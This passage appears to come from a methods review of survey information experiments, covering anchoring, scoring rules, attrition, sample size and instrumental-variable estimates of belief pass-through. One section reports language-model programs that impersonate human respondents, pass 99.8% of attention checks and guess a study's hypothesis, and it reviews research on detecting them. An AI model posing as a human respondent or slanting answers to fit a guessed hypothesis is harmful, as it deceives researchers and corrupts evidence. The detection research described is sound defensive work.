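Researchers can test for anchoring by giving a separate group an irrelevant number. They might tell this group that 70% of households own a bicycle, then ask what share of their tasks machines could do. Any drift towards 70 measures the effect of the number itself. Researchers can also ask about a related quantity on a different scale. Workers who have read a percentage could say how many years they expect their job to last, or describe the risk in words. Neither answer can copy the figure, though verbal answers are hard to compare across people.

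Measuring beliefs again later also helps, because anchoring is short-lived. When Armona and colleagues told people about past house prices, the learning rate was 0.18 immediately and 0.13 two months later, so most of the original revision was not copying. The 0.05 that faded may have been copying, but participants may also have forgotten the figure or heard newer ones.

Careless answers usually hide an effect rather than create one. Suppose a fifth of the participants in each group click through without reading. They don't respond to the information they were given, so an effect of 0.15 standard deviations among the others shrinks to 0.12 in the whole sample. The researchers would then need about 1.6 times as many people to detect it as reliably. Haaland and colleagues recommend several attention checks, such as an instruction buried in a paragraph to name a particular colour, with an explanation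 of why the check is there. In the research they cite, such checks did not change the estimated treatment effects.

Some answers are rough because people don't know the scale. Few people have any idea what a normal ratio of public debt to national income is, so they pick a round number. Roth and colleagues gave participants the ratio for an earlier year or another country before asking about the United States, and the answers became less scattered and less rounded. This deliberate anchor doesn't distort the comparison between the informed and control groups as long as both see the same one, but it does affect how large the public's misperception appears to be.

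### When payment distorts a belief

Paying for accuracy should discourage careless answers, but the payment rule can create errors of its own. A bonus for coming close to the right number rewards people for giving the value they think most likely, even if their average expectation is different. To get honest probabilities, economists use scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, the payment on a $1 bonus is

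1 − (report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the worker believes there is a 30% chance that their employer will cut jobs. The expected payment for reporting r is

1 − 0.3 × (1 − r)² − 0.7 × r².

An honest report of 0.3 earns 79 cents on average, while a report of 0.5 earns 75 cents. Honest reporting earns the most, but an error of 20 percentage points costs only 4 cents, so the worker has little reason to think hard. The rule also assumes that people don't mind risk. A newer version, the binarised scoring rule, avoids that assumption by paying a fixed prize with a probability that depends on accuracy, but it has the same weak incentive.

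Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people understand the binarised rule. One group received a full explanation of the payments and another received none. According to Haaland and colleagues, the group without the explanation reported truthfully much more often. Those who received it seem to have misunderstood the formula and tried to earn more by misreporting. If such confusion leads people to report probabilities closer to 50%, a study will understate both how wrong they were at first and how much they changed their beliefs. Haaland and colleagues therefore suggest telling participants that honest answers are in their best interest and putting the mathematics behind a link.

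### More than one change at a time

Even when a study measures beliefs accurately, something other than the measured belief may have changed the outcome. A message about automation makes workers think about automation, and this effect, called priming, may be enough to make training seem urgent. The message may also annoy people by correcting them, alarm them, or make them more certain of what they already believed. In a study with a passive control group, only the informed group is exposed to these effects.

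Asking everyone for a prior reduces the problem, because workers in the control group then also have to think about automation. Many researchers also check whether the effect is larger among people whose priors were further from the signal. A correction should mainly affect people with inaccurate priors, whereas a reminder should affect everyone similarly. This check provides useful evidence but not proof, since people with inaccurate priors may be more responsive for other reasons, and a large correction is also more likely to alarm someone.

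An active control group deals better with the side effects of receiving information. Researchers could show half of the workers Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American workers are in occupations at high risk of automation, and the other half the 9% estimate by Arntz and colleagues, so that both groups read about automation and receive an expert figure. Haaland and colleagues argue that side effects, including emotional ones, should then be similar in the two groups. This is plausible for attention but less so for emotion, because 47% is frightening and 9% is comforting. Researchers who want to rule out fear as an explanation still have to ask participants how worried they are.

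The design also requires two truthful signals, but last year's inflation, for example, has only one official figure. Some researchers avoid this problem without deceiving anyone by using signals that are true with a known probability. They might tell participants that a statement has a 75% chance of being correct, then show some of them the true statement and others its opposite. Someone who initially thought the two statements equally likely should now give the true one a 75% or 25% chance, depending on which they saw. However, people don't receive information this way in ordinary life, and they can more easily dismiss a signal they dislike as one of the false ones.

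Cross-learning, in which information about one thing changes beliefs about another, is harder to prevent through experimental design. Coibion and colleagues found that telling people about inflation also changed their expectations for economic growth. If those people then spend less, either belief could be the reason.

The invented worker shows how far this can mislead. The expert figure raised their belief about automation by 10 points and their chance of taking a course by 3 points, a pass-through of 0.3. Suppose it also raised their expected chance of losing their job within a year by 5 points. If each point of belief about automation adds 0.1 points to the chance of taking a course, and each point of fear about the job adds 0.4, the total is

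10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3 points.

The researcher who measured only the first belief reports a pass-through three times too large.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. News about automation outside an experiment would probably raise both beliefs too, so 0.3 may be a good estimate of the effect of a public information campaign, but it is a poor one for an economic model in which beliefs about automation change and fear of dismissal stays fixed. To separate the two beliefs, researchers can give everyone the same information about job losses, though this may draw attention away from the main message. They can at least measure the beliefs most likely to move together. Link and colleagues told people about future interest rates and also asked about inflation, since people who expect both to rise may not expect borrowing to become more expensive in real terms.

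### Who takes part, and who returns

The best samples come from panels that a survey company has chosen at random from the whole population. These panels are expensive, and in the United States typically only 5% to 15% of those invited respond. Most information experiments therefore use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and match the sample to the population on characteristics such as age, sex and income.

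An unrepresentative sample can distort estimates of what people believe more than estimates of how they respond to a correction. If panel members follow the news more closely than other people, the researcher will underestimate how wrong the public is about inflation. The estimated effect of a correction may still be about right, provided that panel members respond to it much as others would. Haaland and colleagues' review cites fairly encouraging evidence on this. Haaland and Roth got similar experimental results from an opt-in panel and a random one, and Coppock repeated 15 political survey experiments on Mechanical Turk and got results close to those from national samples.

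Opt-in panels pay people for each survey they complete, which attracts some who will give any answer to finish. Pew Research Center (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three ways of removing these respondents from a survey of 11,114 Americans. Trap questions would have excluded 18% of respondents, an automated prescreening service 48%, and a requirement to match a voter record 64%. The trap questions and the prescreening service improved the data somewhat, and by similar amounts, but matching to voter records did not reduce error.

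Some participants also drop out before the follow-up survey (attrition). If they drop out at random, the study only loses precision. But if the information affects who returns, the participants who received it are no longer comparable with those who didn't, and this can go unnoticed when both groups have the same dropout rate.

Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, half of them keen on training (a 30% chance of taking a course) and half not (10%). The expert figure has no effect on these plans. In the control group, 30% of both types drop out, so the average stays at 20%. In the informed group, the message bores the workers who are not keen, and 40% of them drop out, compared with 20% of the keen ones. Both groups now have 700 members. But the informed group has 400 keen workers and 300 others, and its average is

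(400 × 30 + 300 × 10) / 700 = 21.4%.

The researcher finds a 1.4-point effect that does not exist. In this case, the researcher could detect the problem by comparing the first-round answers of those who returned in each group, because the informed workers who returned were keener from the start. This comparison would miss differences in anything the first survey did not measure.

### Sample size and selective reporting

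Haaland and colleagues' advice of at least 700 people per group follows from a standard formula. With two equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. The 1.96 sets the 5% level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance (the statistical power). For d = 0.15 this gives 15.7 / 0.0225, or about 700.

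| True effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 |
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.15 | 700 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large, which matters most for behaviour. Suppose a signal moves beliefs by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief moves behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. The signal then moves behaviour by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 standard deviations. A study with 100 people per group would have a 94% chance of detecting the change in belief but only about an 11% chance of detecting the change in behaviour.

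Information can shift preferences by about 0.15 standard deviations. Haaland and Roth showed Americans research evidence that low-skilled immigration had not harmed the labour market, which moved beliefs by 0.17 standard deviations and support for such immigration by 0.14. In other studies, preferences changed little. Kuziemko and colleagues made participants 12 percentage points more likely to believe that income inequality had increased, with little effect on the policies they wanted. Haaland and colleagues advise using a larger sample for outcomes that are hard to shift, such as whether people vote, than for stated intentions.

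Small studies can also produce exaggerated estimates. With 175 people per group, an estimate has to reach 0.21 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.15, only 29% of such studies will produce a significant positive estimate, and each of those estimates will be at least 40% too high. If journals prefer significant results, most published estimates will be exaggerated in this way.

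Testing many outcomes makes false findings more likely. If a message has no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who reports only that outcome presents a chance result as an effect. The problem is just as serious when a researcher splits the sample by age, party and education until some group seems to respond.

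Researchers can correct for testing many outcomes by using a stricter significance threshold. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of survey answers, used the Šidák correction, which for ten outcomes lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.005. The stricter threshold requires a larger sample, nearly 1,200 per group instead of 700 for an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Choosing one main outcome in advance often avoids the need for these extra participants. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, lets readers check that the main outcome was not chosen afterwards, but it works only if they compare the paper with the plan. A public register also records studies that found nothing and never appeared in a journal.

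### Answers written by language models

All of these methods assume that a person answered the questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used a language model to complete surveys by itself, in the role of a person with a given age, education and income. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so careful and consistent answers no longer show that a respondent is human.

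Westwood also asked the program to guess the purpose of a well-known political experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack democracies. It guessed correctly in 85% of trials in one version and 96% in the other. For an information experiment, that may be worse than random answers. If a share s of the sample consists of programs, the measured effect is

(1 − s) × effect among people + s × effect among programs.

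If the programs ignore the signal, they dilute the result, just as careless people do. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, cite a simulation in which AI help on 10% of answers reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which is what the formula gives if the programs' effect is zero. But programs could also create a false effect if they guess the hypothesis and shift their answers to confirm it. If they shift their answers by a full standard deviation and make up 10% of the sample, the study will find an effect of 0.10 even if no human responds to the signal. If they make up 1%, the false effect is 0.01, too small to matter in most studies.

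Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey is much easier than operating undetected on a platform that checks identities and tracks each account over time. They distinguish between a program that does this, a program that someone points at a single survey, and a person who asks a chatbot for help. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code, which prevents others from checking the result. The journal rejected the reply. One co-author works for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and another used to advise the company. Distinguishing the three types of AI use is still useful because the evidence on each is different.

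Estimates of how many survey respondents are programs working alone conflict. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. Most of the automated respondents they detected looked more like older kinds of bots than language models. But Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that the share of participants who failed their AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms.

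The tests probably explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues counted everyone who failed, but 2.4% of people failed even when they took the tests in person. Allowing for that, a 6% failure rate implies that about 4% of respondents were programs. The share would be lower still if people pay less attention at home than under observation. Gordon and colleagues relied mainly on an automated check of the respondent's software. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a trial in which Prolific's check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But the trial covered only five AI systems, one of which Prolific had built, and a check can miss a kind of program that nobody has tested it on.

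Researchers have mistakenly attributed careless human answers to software before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in one of their samples came from people. Other researchers have since argued that most poor answers of this kind do come from people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Gordon and colleagues found that the quality of human answers varied between types of platform by several times the effect of AI.

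Some Prolific participants use chatbots to help them complete studies. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users and matched them to 712,930 of their survey submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over time. 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Researchers paid for nearly all the affected submissions, including all 60 where the instructions had banned AI and a payment decision had been made. The true rate may be higher, because three-quarters of the participants also used other chatbots, and Sehgal and colleagues could not see that use.

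How many participants seem to use AI depends heavily on the recruitment platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected that fewer than 10% of their participants on Prolific had help from AI, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. The exact figures are uncertain because they inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text and had only about 50 people in each condition. But the difference is too large to be due to chance, so older evidence in favour of Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to its quality today.

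Chatbot use is a particular problem for information experiments because a worker in the control group who asks a chatbot what share of their tasks machines could do may receive the figure that the researchers are withholding. The worker's prior then looks more accurate than it was, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the affected submissions involved questions of knowledge or reasoning. More than half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for written answers does not examine.

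Checks can detect AI-generated survey responses, but imperfectly. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI systems through the same survey 40 times each. Each system failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. Written answers to open questions were the best way to tell the systems from people. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors easily spotted simple uses of AI but did little better than guessing when a program imitated a whole person. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

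Even a good check for AI programs can remove more people than programs when programs are rare. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI programs and with people in a laboratory. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that also recruited on Prolific, reports that 98% of the Prolific participants in that comparison passed a video-based check, as did 17% of the programs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 respondents are programs. At these rates, the check would remove 83 of the 100 programs and 198 of the 9,900 people. If 10% were programs, it would remove 830 programs and 180 people.

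If researchers exclude people because of something they wrote after seeing the signal, the signal may have influenced who was excluded, which creates the same bias as attrition. Celebi and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly for a first survey, then inviting to the main study only those who gave high-quality answers. In an information experiment, this screening happens before random assignment, so it cannot make the groups differ, but the results then apply to a more careful set of people than the original panel.

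Researchers will have to keep measuring how common AI answers are. Rilla and colleagues tested their systems in January and February 2026, and three of the systems already ran on a private computer at no cost beyond electricity. Rates on the better platforms may be low partly because of the expense and effort that programs used to require, and both are falling.

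## Estimating the effect of a changed belief

Even if people answered honestly and the belief that the researchers measured is the one that changed, the researchers still have to calculate the pass-through. The right calculation depends on what the control group saw.

### Passive and active control groups

An experiment with a passive control group measures the effect of giving people a figure compared with giving them nothing, which is the comparison a ministry needs when deciding whether to pay for an information campaign. An experiment with an active control group measures the effect of giving people one figure compared with another, a choice that few campaigns involve.

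The active design, however, has an advantage for estimating the effect of a belief. Under the updating formula, how much more certain people become after seeing a figure depends on how precise they think it is, whatever its value. Vilfort and Zhang point out that two equally credible figures should therefore leave both groups equally certain, so that only their estimates differ. In a passive design, only the informed group becomes more certain. If households spend more because they feel surer about the economy, a researcher who measures only their average forecast will attribute the extra spending to the forecast.

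The two designs also cover different ranges of belief. The invented worker moved from 30% to 40% after seeing a figure of 70%, so a passive design compares the worker's plans at 30% and 40%. An active design with figures of 70% and 50% compares plans at 40% and 35%. If the worker starts to seriously consider training only above 35%, the active design will find a larger pass-through, but each estimate is correct for the range it covers.

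Each design relies on a different assumption. A passive design assumes that telling people what they already believe has the same effect on their estimate as telling them nothing. Someone who expects 3% inflation and reads a forecast of 3% should still say 3%. Vilfort and Zhang call this control-group stability. It can fail if the first question prompts people in the control group to look up the answer. This is less likely for facts that are hard to find, such as colleagues' pay. The figure people are given must also measure the same thing they were asked to estimate.

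In an active design, participants must find the two figures equally credible (treatment-group neutrality). It helps to present both in the same way and attribute both to experts. The figures also cannot be too far apart, because people may distrust the more extreme one.

A passive control group is therefore better for judging a campaign, or when there is only one true figure to show. An active one is usually better for estimating pass-through, especially if people's certainty also affects what they do.

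### When the average hides the effect

When upward and downward revisions cancel out on average, their effects on plans can too. Suppose the experts' figure in a passive design is 60%, and half the workers start out believing 30% and half 90%. All have a learning rate of 0.25 and a pass-through of 0.4.

| Prior | Gap (signal minus prior) | Change in belief | Change in planned chance of training |
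|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +30 | +7.5 | +3 |
| 90% | −30 | −7.5 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remedy is to let the effect of the information depend on the gap:

Y = b₀ + b₁ Gap + b₂ Treated + b₃ (Treated × Gap) + error.

Here Y is the planned chance of training, and Treated equals 1 for workers who saw the figure and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b₁ measures how plans differ between people with different priors without the information, and b₃ is the effect of the information per point of the gap. In the example, b₃ is 3 / 30 = 0.1, which is the learning rate times the pass-through.

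The coefficient b₂ is the message's effect on someone whose prior was already correct, and here it is zero. If the message had also reminded everyone that training exists, and this reminder had raised all plans by 2 points, the changes would have been +5 and −1. Then b₂ would be 2 and b₃ would still be 0.1, so the regression separates the effect of the reminder from the effect of the correction.

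That separation works only if both halves learn at the same rate. Suppose the workers who started at 90% were more certain of their initial beliefs and lowered their plans by only 1 point. Then b₂ would be 1 and b₃ would be 0.067, even with no reminder effect.

### The two stages

The coefficient b₃ is still a reduced-form effect, which combines learning with pass-through. Regressing plans directly on posteriors would bring back the problem of omitted variables. Two-stage least squares avoids it by using only the differences in belief that random assignment created. For a passive design, the equations are

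first stage: posterior = a₀ + a₁ Gap + a₂ (Treated × Gap) + error

second stage: Y = c₀ + c₁ Gap + c₂ (predicted posterior) + error.

The first stage estimates how much the figure changed beliefs, and a₂ is the learning rate. The second stage relates plans to the posteriors that the first stage predicts, and c₂ is the pass-through. Treated × Gap, the variable that brings in the random assignment, is called the instrument. With one instrument, c₂ is the effect on plans per point of gap divided by the effect on beliefs per point of gap, or 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4.

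In an active design, assignment to the higher figure can serve as the instrument by itself. If the two groups have average beliefs of 46% and 38%, and average planned chances of training of 24% and 22%, the pass-through is (24 − 22) / (46 − 38) = 0.25.

The experiment randomises who sees the figure but not how wrong people were beforehand, so Gap appears in both equations of the passive design. But *When is TSLS Actually LATE* shows that once researchers add control variables, two-stage least squares generally gives a positively weighted average of people's responses only if the equations include a separate term for every combination of the controls. Simple randomisation largely avoids this problem because everyone has the same chance of seeing the figure, whatever their gap.

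Besides random assignment, the method needs three assumptions. The first is that the information changes the belief. If the belief barely changes, the researcher divides by a number close to zero, and small random differences produce huge estimates.

The second assumption is that the information affects the outcome only through the measured belief. Cross-learning violates this assumption, as does a change in certainty that affects behaviour. An emotional reaction does not violate it as long as the emotion works by changing the measured belief. Researchers can sometimes check which feature of a belief matters. For example, Cullen and Perez-Truglia asked employees and human resources managers about pay information, and participants said average pay was most relevant to them.

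Brüll and colleagues consider a breach unlikely in their survey of German employers because outside news is unlikely to reach only one group in the few minutes the survey takes. But the automation score itself could have changed employers' other beliefs, such as those about their competitors' plans.

The third assumption is that the information moves no one's belief the wrong way. In an active design, each person's belief after seeing the higher figure must be at least as high as it would have been after seeing the lower one. In a passive design, people must move their beliefs towards the figure. This assumption can fail when the figure and the belief are about different things. Coibion and colleagues gave some participants information about unemployment and measured their expectations of inflation. Some people may think that high unemployment goes with low inflation and others that it goes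 with high inflation, and researchers cannot tell from their priors about inflation who thinks which.

### Errors in reported beliefs

Random errors in reported beliefs make an ordinary regression understate pass-through. Suppose workers' true beliefs and the errors in their answers both have a standard deviation of 10 points. Half of the variance in the answers is then noise, so the regression estimates a true pass-through of 0.4 as 0.2.

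Two-stage least squares avoids this because typing errors and hasty guesses are unrelated to who saw the figure. Errors in the prior make the gap noisy, but they shrink the estimated effects on beliefs and on plans by the same proportion. If the estimated learning rate is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate of b₃ is 0.08 instead of 0.10, and the ratio is still 0.4.

Errors that are not random do not cancel as fully. Brüll and colleagues warn that asking for the prior and the posterior in different ways can strongly bias the estimated effects on both beliefs and outcomes. They also estimate pass-through a second way, with a regression that includes the prior directly, and treat agreement between the two results as support for the method. This is a useful check on the calculation, but it can't detect whether the information affects outcomes other than through the belief, because both estimates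 assume it does not.

Haaland and colleagues recommend another remedy for random errors, using one measure of a belief as an instrument for a second measure of it. Giglio and colleagues did this for expected stock returns, with a single-number forecast and a set of probabilities as the two measures. This method works only if the errors in the two answers are unrelated, so it would not help with someone who exaggerates in both.

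### Whose response the estimate describes

People differ in their pass-through, and two-stage least squares does not weight them equally. For example, half the workers might raise their belief by 20 points and respond weakly, while the other half raise it by 5 points and respond strongly.

| | Change in belief | Response per point | Change in plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
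| Second half | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 12.5 | 0.30 | 2.25 |

Two-stage least squares divides the average change in plans by the average change in belief, which gives 2.25 / 12.5 = 0.18. This is below the average response of 0.30 because the first half, whose response is 0.1, accounts for 80% of the total movement in beliefs and so gets 80% of the weight: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

The right estimate to use depends on how beliefs change. For a campaign that moves beliefs as the experiment did, using 0.18 gives the correct prediction, a change of 12.5 × 0.18 = 2.25 points, whereas using 0.30 would give 3.75. If an event raised everyone's belief by the same amount, 0.30 would be the right estimate.

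Using Treated × Gap as the instrument can give even more weight to people with large gaps. Suppose the figure is 90% and everyone has a learning rate of 0.25. The first half start at 10% and the second half at 70%, so their beliefs again rise by 20 and 5 points. Each person's weight is now proportional to the change in belief times the gap, which is 20 × 80 = 1,600 for the first half and 5 × 20 = 100 for the second. The first half get 94% of the weight, and the estimate falls to 0.12.

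### When weights turn negative

Some people can receive a negative weight, and the estimate may then have the wrong sign. Suppose a researcher with a passive control group uses assignment alone as the instrument. Half the workers start with beliefs that are too low, and they raise their beliefs by 10 points and their plans by 1 point (0.1 per point of belief). The other half start with beliefs that are too high, and they lower their beliefs by 5 points and their plans by 2.5 points (0.5 per point). On average, beliefs rise by 2.5 points and plans fall by 0.75, so the estimate is −0.3 even though every worker's plans moved in the same direction as their beliefs.

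Reversing the sign of the changes for people who started too high solves this problem. It gives (1 + 2.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.23, an average in which everyone has a positive weight.

Vilfort and Zhang examined four instruments that economists use in passive designs. Two of them, Treated × the direction of the gap (+1 or −1) and Treated × Gap, make this correction. The other two add Treated as a separate instrument, alongside Treated × Gap or Treated × prior. Although Treated helps to detect reminder effects in the simpler regression, adding it here lets the first stage fit a line that predicts a fall in belief for some people whose beliefs rose, and the estimate then gives those people negative weight.

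Vilfort and Zhang simulated this with 10,000 people whose priors were spread evenly between 0 and 2 and who saw a signal of 1. People with higher priors were less certain and so learned faster. Given these settings, the fitted line predicts a downward revision for anyone starting above about 0.72. But the 14% of people who started between 0.72 and 1 revised upwards. The two sound instruments gave an estimate of 0.077, compared with 0.039 from the two faulty ones.

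The simple average of the responses built into the simulation is about 0.17, and even the sound instruments produced estimates less than half that size. Avoiding negative weights makes an estimate interpretable, but the estimate can still differ from the average response.

The choice of instrument also matters in real data. Kumar and colleagues told some firms that professional forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4%, and six months later compared each firm's actual changes with its plans. When Vilfort and Zhang re-estimated the results with the two sound instruments, the effects on prices and employment were between a half and two-thirds as large as with the faulty ones. The effect on advertising budgets fell to a third and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the estimates differ between instruments is fairly weak (p-values of about 0.08 for prices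 and employment), and the forecast may also have changed firms' certainty.

Estimates can differ between instruments for reasons other than negative weights. Among the German workers who learned what similar workers earn, three instruments gave similar estimates of the effect on plans to negotiate a raise. The fourth, the direction of the gap, gave an estimate 30% to 40% larger. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if the workers who were most wrong about pay also cared least about it.

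### Estimating the average response

Balla-Elliott argues that this pattern is common, because people who depend on a belief have usually informed themselves before the experiment. A study of recession expectations by Roth, Settele and Wohlfart fits the first half of the explanation, that uncertain people learn more. All of the updating in that study came from people who described themselves as at least somewhat unsure.

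Balla-Elliott proposes estimating the average response with local least squares, which compares people who would have reacted to the information in the same way. In an active design with figures of 70% and 50%, a worker with a prior of 30% and a learning rate of 0.25 ends up at 40% or 35%. Everyone with the same prior and learning rate has the same two possible posteriors, and random assignment decides which one they hold. Comparing their plans therefore gives the pass-through for people with that prior and learning rate.

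Controlling for the prior alone is not enough. A worker who also starts at 30% but has a learning rate of 0.5 ends up at 50% or 40%, and people who learn quickly may differ from others in how they respond.

In an active design, the researcher

1. calculates each person's learning rate,
2. ranks people by that rate,
3. regresses the outcome on the posterior, with the prior as a control, among people in a narrow window of similar ranks,
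4. repeats this along the whole ranking and averages the results so that each person counts equally.

For the two halves of the workforce in the earlier example, the separate regressions would give 0.1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.30.

The assumptions become stricter as the experiment reveals less about how people learn. In an active design, a person's learning rate must not depend on which figure they see. Someone who accepts welcome news but dismisses unwelcome news violates this assumption.

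In a passive design, the researcher doesn't observe the control group learning, so has to infer its learning rates. One way is to ask people how uncertain their priors are and assume that everyone considers the figure equally precise. The other is to predict learning from characteristics such as age, which works only if those characteristics capture all the differences between people.

The third type of study, the panel design, compares each person's answers before and after the information. The standard panel regression can also produce negative weights, because people whose beliefs moved less than average partly serve as a comparison group for the rest. Local least squares instead compares people whose beliefs changed by a given amount with people whose beliefs hardly changed. It requires no assumption about how people learn, but assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed their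 plans in the same way. It therefore loses some of the benefit of randomisation, because who changes their beliefs is not random.

Local least squares is also more sensitive to errors in individual answers. If someone starts at 30%, sees a figure of 32% and then answers 36%, the calculated learning rate is 3, far outside the normal range. Researchers therefore drop people with very small gaps or very low learning rates. The resulting average covers only people who learned something, so it does not show how those who ignored the figure would respond to a change of belief.

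### Six studies re-estimated

Balla-Elliott applied the method to six published studies. The outcomes are in different units, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last column shows how the estimate varies with the width of the window.

| Belief and outcome | Design | Standard estimate | Local least squares | Range across windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
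| Earnings by subject and students' choice of major | Panel | 0.32 (0.09) | 0.87 (0.33) | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| House prices and investment in housing | Panel | 1.15 (0.23) | 1.80 (0.38) | 1.64 to 1.80 |
| Gender wage gap and support for equality policies | Active | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.16 (0.04) | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Recession and own risk of unemployment | Active | 0.76 (0.44) | 0.88 (0.37) | 0.35 to 1.14 |
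| Economic growth and firms' employment | Passive | 0.47 (0.19) | 1.79 (0.47) | 1.37 to 2.04 |
| Others' protest turnout and own willingness to protest | Passive | 0.68 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.13) | 0.18 throughout |

The estimate was higher than the standard one in five of the six studies, and more than twice as high in two. In those five, the people who updated least tended to respond most strongly. The study of recession expectations supports this only weakly, because its estimate falls below the standard one when the window is wider. The other four increases hold at every window width Balla-Elliott tried.

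The new estimates are also much less precise. In four of the five studies where the estimate rose, the standard estimate still lies within the 95% confidence interval of the new one. (This comparison is rough because both estimates use the same data.) The exception is the experiment on firms by Kumar and colleagues. Vilfort and Zhang's correction for negative weights cut that experiment's estimated effect on employment by about half, while Balla-Elliott's equal weighting nearly quadrupled its standard estimate. The experiment is good evidence that growth expectations affect hiring, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

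The protest study found the opposite, which suggests that people who responded strongly also updated more. But it had a passive control group, and the result depends on predicting how people in that group would have learned. Overall, the six studies suggest that a standard estimate may understate the average response, but they don't justify scaling it up by a fixed factor.

### Choosing information, and replacing it

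*Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, complicates Balla-Elliott's explanation. The researchers separated the information participants wanted from the information they received, and found that beliefs moved more when people received information they had chosen. If people choose information that matters to their decisions, those with strong responses may update more than others, and two-stage least squares would overstate the average response.

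The two explanations are compatible, because someone who wants the information but has not yet looked for it may learn a lot from the researchers. The direction of the error then depends on how easy the information was to find before the experiment.

*Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) proposes shifting beliefs through anchoring, which other experimenters try to rule out, instead of providing information. This avoids deception, and differences in how much people trust a source cannot affect the result.

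This approach also has weaknesses. Anchoring fades quickly, so it suits decisions people make during the survey better than later behaviour. An anchor might also change the number people report without changing what they believe, which would make the estimated pass-through too small. If the decision is itself a number, such as the size of a donation, the anchor could influence it directly, which would violate the assumption that the treatment works only through the belief.

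## Effects on policy preferences

People who learn that a problem is bigger than they thought tend to worry about it more, but their policy preferences often change little. Facts about what a policy does or who pays for it seem to change preferences more.

### Inequality and redistribution

In a standard economic model of voting, support for redistribution grows when incomes become more unequal, because more voters stand to gain from it. Inequality has risen in many rich democracies, yet support for redistribution has stayed flat or fallen. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, mention as one possible reason that people don't know how unequal incomes are. Information experiments can test this explanation.

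In an early test, *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them interactive information on income inequality, on top tax rates and economic growth, and on the estate tax, the US tax on large inheritances. These participants became much more likely to see inequality as a problem, but their views on most taxes and benefits hardly changed. The exception was support for the estate tax, which doubled among people who learned how few estates pay it.

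Learning that inequality is high gives a person reason to support higher taxes only if they also believe that the government should act and that the tax would help. Someone who opposed the estate tax because they expected their own family to pay it can change their mind simply by learning that few families do.

Other researchers have told people where they rank in the income distribution, which also bears on who would pay for redistribution. In Greater Buenos Aires, Cruces and colleagues found that participants who had overestimated their rank wanted more redistribution once they learned their true rank. In Sweden, where most people underestimated their rank, Karadja and colleagues (2017) found that people who learned they ranked higher than they had thought wanted less redistribution. Right-leaning participants accounted for this result.

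Across many studies, the average effect on policy preferences is small. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*, an OECD meta-analysis of 84 information treatments from 36 studies, found a sizeable effect on people's perceptions of inequality and concern about it, but a rather small effect on how much redistribution they wanted. Correcting people's beliefs about their own rank moved preferences in the directions found in Argentina and Sweden, but not by much.

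Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 studies by counting results instead of averaging them. Blesse and colleagues report that 63% of the review's 185 estimates showed no significant effect on support for redistribution, 23% showed an increase and 14% a decrease.

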